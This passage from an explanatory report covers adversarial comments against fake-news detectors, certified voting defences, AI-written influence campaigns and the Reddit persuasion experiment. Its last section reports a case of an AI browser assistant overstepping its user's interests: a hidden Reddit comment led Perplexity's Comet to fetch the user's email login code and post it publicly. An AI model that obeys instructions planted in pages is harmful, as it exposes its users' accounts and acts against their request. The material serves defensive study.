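Another approach is to make the detector depend less on any single message. Zhang and colleagues designed SINCon to do this for rumour detectors that use the tree of replies. During training, the program makes two copies of each conversation, one without the most influential 10% of messages and one without the least influential 10%. The detector learns to represent both copies much like the original, while keeping different conversations distinct. Its verdict should depend about equally on busy and quiet parts of the conversation.

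SINCon needs no malicious comments for training, so it can't overfit to a particular generator. But even if every message had equal influence, fifty replies added to a conversation of ten posts would have 83% of the total influence.

Voting would set a hard limit. The platform would divide the comments under an article into fixed groups, say fifteen, and run the detector on the article together with each group in turn. The label with the most votes would become the verdict. A new comment joins only one group, so it can change only one vote, however misleading it is. If $n_1$ groups vote for the winning label and $n_2$ for the other, the verdict is certain to survive any number of added comments $m$ up to

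$$m\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-e}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $e$ is 1 if a tie would go to the losing label and 0 otherwise. With a majority of 12 to 3, four added comments can at worst make the vote 8 to 7, but a fifth could reverse it. The guarantee holds for every possible comment, even from an attacker who knows the detector's parameters. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, because its protection depends on how closely the training comments resemble the real attack.

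In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this kind of voting to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a classifier's training examples. They split the training data into groups, trained a separate classifier on each, and combined their predictions by voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several classifiers, which can strengthen the guarantee.

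*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applied the vote to the input instead of the training data. Its classifier recognises objects from clouds of up to 10,000 points in space, and an attacker can add, delete or move points. The method divided each cloud into 400 groups and could guarantee a correct answer for 79% of objects when an attacker changed up to 50 points. An undefended classifier lost much of its accuracy when a single point changed. Adding a comment to a thread is mathematically like adding a point to a cloud, so the same proof applies.

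### Making the vote work for threads

A comment's group must not depend on the other comments. Levine and Feizi used a hash function, which turns each item into a number that determines its group. If a platform instead sorted comments by popularity and assigned them to groups in turn, one new comment near the top could move all those below it into different groups and change every vote.

For a thread, the platform could hash the account name instead of the comment text. All comments from one account would then fall into the same group, and the guarantee's limit would be on the number of accounts instead of comments. Account verification would become more useful, because an attacker would need at least one verified account for each vote they wanted to change.

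Groups without comments can vote on the article alone. A newly published article would then start with a vote of 15 to 0, and the attacker would need to change eight groups to reverse it. If the platform also kept the hash function secret, eight comments would land in eight different groups only about 10% of the time.

The guarantee gets weaker if the detector uses a fixed number of comments, such as the first ten. An early adversarial comment then pushes out a genuine one, so it can affect two groups. A majority of 12 to 3 would withstand two adversarial comments instead of four. Genuine replies to an adversarial comment also count as new comments, because the guarantee assumes the rest of the thread stays the same.

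Detectors that use the whole reply tree need a voting defense that can handle added nodes, because every new reply adds one. *AGNNCert* (2025) reports that GNNCert, an earlier voting method for graphs, can't defend against added nodes. AGNNCert aims to provide guarantees against arbitrary changes to a graph.

The closest tests on text concern language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide the retrieved passages into groups, get a separate answer from each, and combine the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. On one set of questions about current events, accuracy was 71% with the defence and 69% without it. They could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, in an evaluation focused on cases such as one malicious passage among ten.

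*PRA-RAG* (2026) addresses the same problem by measuring similarity, which may work less well for comments. It represents combinations of passages as points in space and selects from the region that contains most of the clean combinations. Its guarantee holds only if every combination with a malicious passage lies clearly outside that region. Comments that fit their context are designed to violate this assumption, and the comments that Tong and colleagues generated were not obvious outliers. Voting doesn't require malicious comments to look different from genuine ones.

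### What voting costs in accuracy

The drawback of voting is that each vote uses less information. Levine and Feizi measured this effect for poisoned training data in image recognition. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove while at least half of the test images would still certainly be labelled correctly.

| Images | Groups | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
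|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small colour photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

More groups allow a larger majority, but each classifier learns from fewer examples. For handwritten digits, using more groups slightly reduced accuracy but strengthened the guarantee. For photographs and traffic signs, it worsened both, because the individual classifiers had become too weak to agree.

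A comment-aware detector should lose less accuracy, because every group would still include the whole article. If each vote is at least as accurate as a good text-only detector, voting can lose at most roughly the accuracy that the comments add. The platform would have to train the detector on articles with only one or two comments. Dividing an average GossipCop thread of about 24 comments among fifteen groups would leave each group with 1.6 comments on average and about three groups with none. Zhang, Jia and colleagues likewise got their best guarantees when they trained the classifier on small groups of points.

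However, limiting the influence of harmful comments also limits the influence of helpful ones. In a vote among fifteen groups, the useful objection in dEFEND's citizenship example could change only one vote. Xiang and colleagues note that a reliable answer is possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones, but many threads contain just one or two informative comments. Well-informed readers will find a 12-to-3 vote for the wrong label just as hard to reverse as an attacker would.

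### Ignoring comments

A platform can avoid the problem entirely by using a detector that doesn't read comments, but it loses whatever accuracy comments add. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, dEFEND's F1 exceeded that of the best text-only model by 0.068 on PolitiFact and 0.083 on GossipCop. Part of these gaps may come from other differences in the models' design.

Whether a detector should read comments depends on how often attacks happen. If comments add $g$ to F1 on clean threads and an attack lowers F1 by $L$, ignoring comments is better once the share of attacked articles exceeds $g/L$. On Weibo16, the attack lowered dEFEND's F1 by 0.175. If comments add as much to F1 there as on PolitiFact or GossipCop, ignoring them would be better if attackers targeted more than 39% to 47% of articles. For GenFEND, which lost 0.337, the threshold would be 20% to 25%. After robust training, GenFEND's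 F1 on attacked threads was 0.048 below its original clean score, which is less than the assumed gain from comments. Using comments would then be better even if attackers targeted every article, provided that the training didn't lower accuracy on clean threads.

This calculation is rough, because F1 scores don't average exactly and the value of comments may differ between datasets. It also weights all articles equally, whereas an attacker will choose stories where a wrong verdict does the most harm. A platform might reasonably have its detector ignore comments on a few sensitive stories long before attacks become common.

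Ignoring comments also protects against demotion more completely than against promotion. An outsider who wants a true story flagged can't edit the article, so he has no way to influence a detector that reads only the article's text. A publisher of fake news can still rewrite his own article, for instance by changing its tone, as Tahmasebi and colleagues did.

Another option is to run the detector with and without the comments and send the article to a human reviewer when the verdicts differ. A useful objection from a reader would then lead to a check, and an adversarial comment couldn't change the label by itself. Such a comment could still waste a reviewer's time, so an attacker with many accounts might try to overwhelm the reviewers.

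## What is known about comment attacks outside the laboratory

Meta has said that it uses readers' comments to find likely misinformation, so at least one large platform has had a system that an adversarial comment could mislead. But none of the campaigns described below involved a comment written to change a classifier's output. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented machine-written comments aimed at people, and security researchers have shown that a comment can make an AI assistant act against its user's interests.

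### How Meta uses comments

Facebook's *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (2019) describes a machine-learning model that looks for potential misinformation. Its signals included comments expressing disbelief and whether the Page sharing a post had spread misinformation before. Posts it flagged would go to community reviewers, who would identify the main claim and look for sources that supported or refuted it.

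The signal also appears in Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, which covers countries outside the United States. Meta's technology uses comments expressing disbelief, along with other reactions and users' reports of false information, to predict which posts are misinformation. Those posts may appear lower in people's feeds until a fact-checker reviews them. A warning label or a longer-lasting cut in distribution depends on the fact-checker's rating.

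Meta's model therefore has less power than the detectors in the experiments, whose verdicts are final. If comments led it to pick out a true story, the story might lose readers for a while and take up a fact-checker's time. The effect could last longer if the model missed a false story, because the post might never reach a fact-checker, although fact-checkers also find posts themselves.

Whether added comments could protect a false story depends on how the model uses the signal, which Meta doesn't explain. If it counts disbelieving comments, an outsider can raise the count but not lower it, so added comments could only help get a story demoted. If it uses their share of the thread, approving comments would lower that share. For example, 10 disbelieving comments make up 20% of a thread of 50, but only 10% after 50 approving comments are added. Meta's documents also don't show how much weight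 the signal has, or whether X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit use anything similar.

In April 2025, Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* explains that contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and that Meta publishes a note only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. In Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, says that the notes carry no penalties. The process as Meta describes it doesn't use the comments under a post, so writing a convincing comment wouldn't help an attacker manipulate it. The attacker would need contributor accounts with opposing rating histories.

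Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. It hopes the notes will become the new standard on its platforms, according to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine*, an AFP report. Meta argues that its 1.4 million American contributors produce more notes than fact-checkers produced checks. However, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Meta's Oversight Board wants the company to keep both systems, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta drops fact-checkers in the 16 countries too, comments expressing disbelief will no longer influence what fact-checkers check there.

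### Provoking a target into breaking the rules

The closest documented case to an attack on a classifier is in OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which included attempts to silence critics abroad.

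One target was Hui Bo, who posts on X. The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to his tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. They wanted X's automated systems to act against his account, and claimed that X had restricted it as a result. OpenAI found that the account was restricted on 29 November 2025, but couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the reports, so the restriction may have had another cause.

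Even if the claim is true, the abusive replies only had to make Hui write something that others could report, not mislead a classifier. An outsider can't add posts to somebody else's account, but can provoke the holder into writing damaging ones. A moderation system that judged Hui's answers without the abuse that prompted them could apply its rules correctly and still do what the attacker wanted.

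The same user described other ways to trigger automated enforcement, including reports of invented violations, some apparently with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. Such attackers may find false reports simpler than adversarial comments, because reporting doesn't require a surrogate model or any knowledge of what a classifier has learned.

### Comment campaigns aimed at people

A campaign in the Philippines put machine-written comments under genuine news reports, where adversarial comments would also appear. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) links the campaign to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. The operators had ChatGPT analyse posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large numbers of comments on each theme, typically up to ten words long. Most of the comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte.

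This is a simple way to fit comments to their context. The theme connects each comment to the post, but the comment doesn't have to respond to earlier comments in the thread.

OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes a network in which one account posted a comment and others replied, so that the thread looked like a real discussion. The accounts were less convincing, since one with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. A filter that checks only the text would miss the mismatch between name and language, but a person might notice it at once.

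Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political views. The operator used Anthropic's model Claude to write replies and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Unlike PETGEN, which imitates an existing history, this operator could build a consistent history from the start. Letting an account ignore most posts probably also makes it look more natural.

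Operators also tried to avoid being recognised as a group. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans complaining that data centres raised electricity prices. Their internal reports recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, backup accounts, and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination. Most experiments on adversarial comments test whether a single text looks suspicious, so they would miss evidence of coordination between accounts.

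The Russian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) told ChatGPT to hide signs of their native language. They used ChatGPT partly to reply to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the operators' channel. In the February report, operators asked for text without em-dashes so that it would look less machine-written. Another set of prompts asked for content that met Meta's guidelines, which is the closest these campaigns came to writing for a moderation system. But a comment that follows the guidelines doesn't mislead a classifier that enforces them.

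### What reach can and cannot show

The threat reports measure success mostly by how people responded:

| Campaign | Activity | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| High Five | Thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook | At most single-digit likes, shares or replies per comment that OpenAI found |
| Sneer Review | Comments and replies, mainly on TikTok and X | Two videos with 25,000 likes in total; about 10,000 views for a typical tweet by the main account |
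| Anthropic's case | Over 100 accounts on X and Facebook | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| "Cyber special operations" | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, by one unit's own count | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments |
| Russian campaign on Substack and elsewhere | Promotional posts and replies | Few views for typical posts |

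Some of these figures are doubtful. Sneer Review's own accounts wrote many of the comments on its posts and may have added some of the likes. The figures for the "cyber special operations" come from an operator reporting on his own unit's work.

Reach also depends heavily on who posts the text. In a Russian-linked operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", one prompt produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the text's origin. That is plausible, but the tweets weren't identical, and six are too few to separate the effect of follower count from that of wording.

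A comment's reach is a poor predictor of its effect on a comment-aware detector. If the detector simply averages the comments, one with no likes counts as much as one with thousands. The High Five operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate comment sections. Enough of their comments under one news report could have reached the attack ratios at which MALCOM succeeded. But MALCOM was trained to generate comments that change a detector's verdict, and the operators' comments were political slogans, so the slogans' effect on a detector is unknown. The slogans might have changed a verdict in a direction the operators didn't want.

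The threat reports show that operators can place many suitable comments under news stories, but they don't include a test of how those comments would affect a classifier. A platform could measure the effect by running a detector on the affected threads with and without the campaign's comments.

The lack of a documented attack on a classifier is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, but an attacker could train a surrogate and select comments on his own computer. The user behind the "cyber special operations" reports claimed that colleagues had experimented with locally run models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The published cases are also selected, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among other kinds of misuse, presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as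 typical. Platforms are better placed to find an attack because they can look for verdicts that changed just after a burst of new comments.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known test of machine-written comments on a live forum took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. University of Zurich researchers tested whether comments written by language models could change people's views. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

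The accounts left more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. A separate bot searched users' profiles so that the replies could suit the person they addressed as well as the post. The comments also used invented identities, including those of a male rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

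The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them and sent a first draft of the results. They had missed the project as a whole, though they may have noticed some of the comments. The slow pace probably helped the project escape notice. Dozens of accounts posted 1,700 comments over four months, or about 14 a day, so each account commented less than once a day on average. By contrast, instructions in one operation from OpenAI's February report required twenty posts a day from each fake account.

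PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports, citing *New Scientist*, that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The university has said that the results will not be published, so the figure is weak evidence. Most people on the forum presumably don't study a stranger's profile before replying or have a colleague check their comment, so some of the AI comments' advantage might come from this extra effort, or from false claims to personal experience, rather than from better arguments.

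The dispute over the ethics was mainly about consent. The moderators called the experiment unauthorised, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them calling it "psychological manipulation". Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also told 404 Media that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

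Secrecy is scientifically useful because people recognise a chatbot much more often when they have been warned. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to encounter some machine-written comments without knowing which ones. That would have been less realistic, but nobody would have unknowingly confided in a chatbot posing as an abuse survivor.

The experiment measured people's opinions, not a classifier's output. A persuasive argument might not change that output, and a comment can change it without arguing anything. The results therefore support the claim that machine-written comments can fit a demanding forum, at least with human review, but they aren't evidence about the success rates in the experiments on detectors.

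### Comments that carry instructions for an AI assistant

A comment can also contain instructions for an AI assistant that reads the page. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in material that the assistant processes for someone else. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated it in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. They work for Brave, which is developing a competing assistant.

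In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post and asks Comet to summarise the page. One comment contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. Comet passes part of the page to its language model without separating the user's request from the page's content, and the model follows the instructions in the comment. Comet then looks up the user's email address, requests a login code, reads the code in the user's email, and posts the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account.

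Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. That protection didn't help here, because the assistant moved between sites with the user's permissions.

An attack on a detector aims for a label, whereas this one aims for an action. If $A$ is the assistant, $q$ the user's request, $x$ the page and $C$ its existing comments, the attacker wants a comment $c$ such that

$$A(q,\;x,\;C\oplus c)=a^*,$$

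where $a^*$ is the action he has chosen. A fake news detector has only two possible outputs, and the worst that a comment can do is produce the wrong one. An assistant's possible actions include anything that its tools and the user's accounts allow.

A thread's genuine comments also offer less protection, because an instruction doesn't need to outweigh them. One comment among three hundred may be enough if it is in the part of the page that the assistant reads. Later comments don't necessarily undo the attack either, because it gets another chance each time a visitor asks for a summary. If each visit had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 500 visits would be $1-0.99^{500}$, or over 99%. Chaikin and Sahib showed that the attack was possible on Comet, but they don't give a success rate for Comet or any other assistant.

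Stealth also works differently for hidden instructions. People see the same words that the detector processes in a MALCOM comment, so anything added to mislead the detector may also look odd to them. An instruction behind a spoiler tag reaches the model but doesn't have to suit the thread if nobody opens the tag, so the human studies of generated comments don't measure this kind of stealth. Hidden instructions may be easier for automatic filters to detect, since a topic filter that processes the full text could flag a comment about login codes under a gardening discussion.

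Giving the assistant only what appears on the screen doesn't reliably remove the difference between what it reads and what people see. Willison (2025) quotes a later report by Brave's security team on instructions in screenshots that people can't see but an assistant can read. The team concluded that the problem affects AI browsers in general.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers separate the user's request from the page and treat the page's contents as untrusted. A model that has read untrusted text may still produce unsafe output, so they also recommend checking each planned action against the request and asking the user to confirm sensitive steps such as sending an email. Summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require reading a login code, so a check on actions could have stopped the attack even after the model had accepted the instructions. They don't measure how well any of these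 defences work.

Perplexity introduced a first fix for Comet two days after Brave reported the problem in July 2025, but a test the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. A test in August suggested that the problem was solved, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then discovered that Comet was still not fully protected.

Finally, Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping these abilities separate from ordinary browsing, since an assistant doesn't need access to a user's email to summarise a discussion. Without that access, an injected comment couldn't obtain the login code, though it might still distort the summary. Similarly, if a language model used as a fake news detector has no tools, a hidden instruction can at worst make it give the wrong label.
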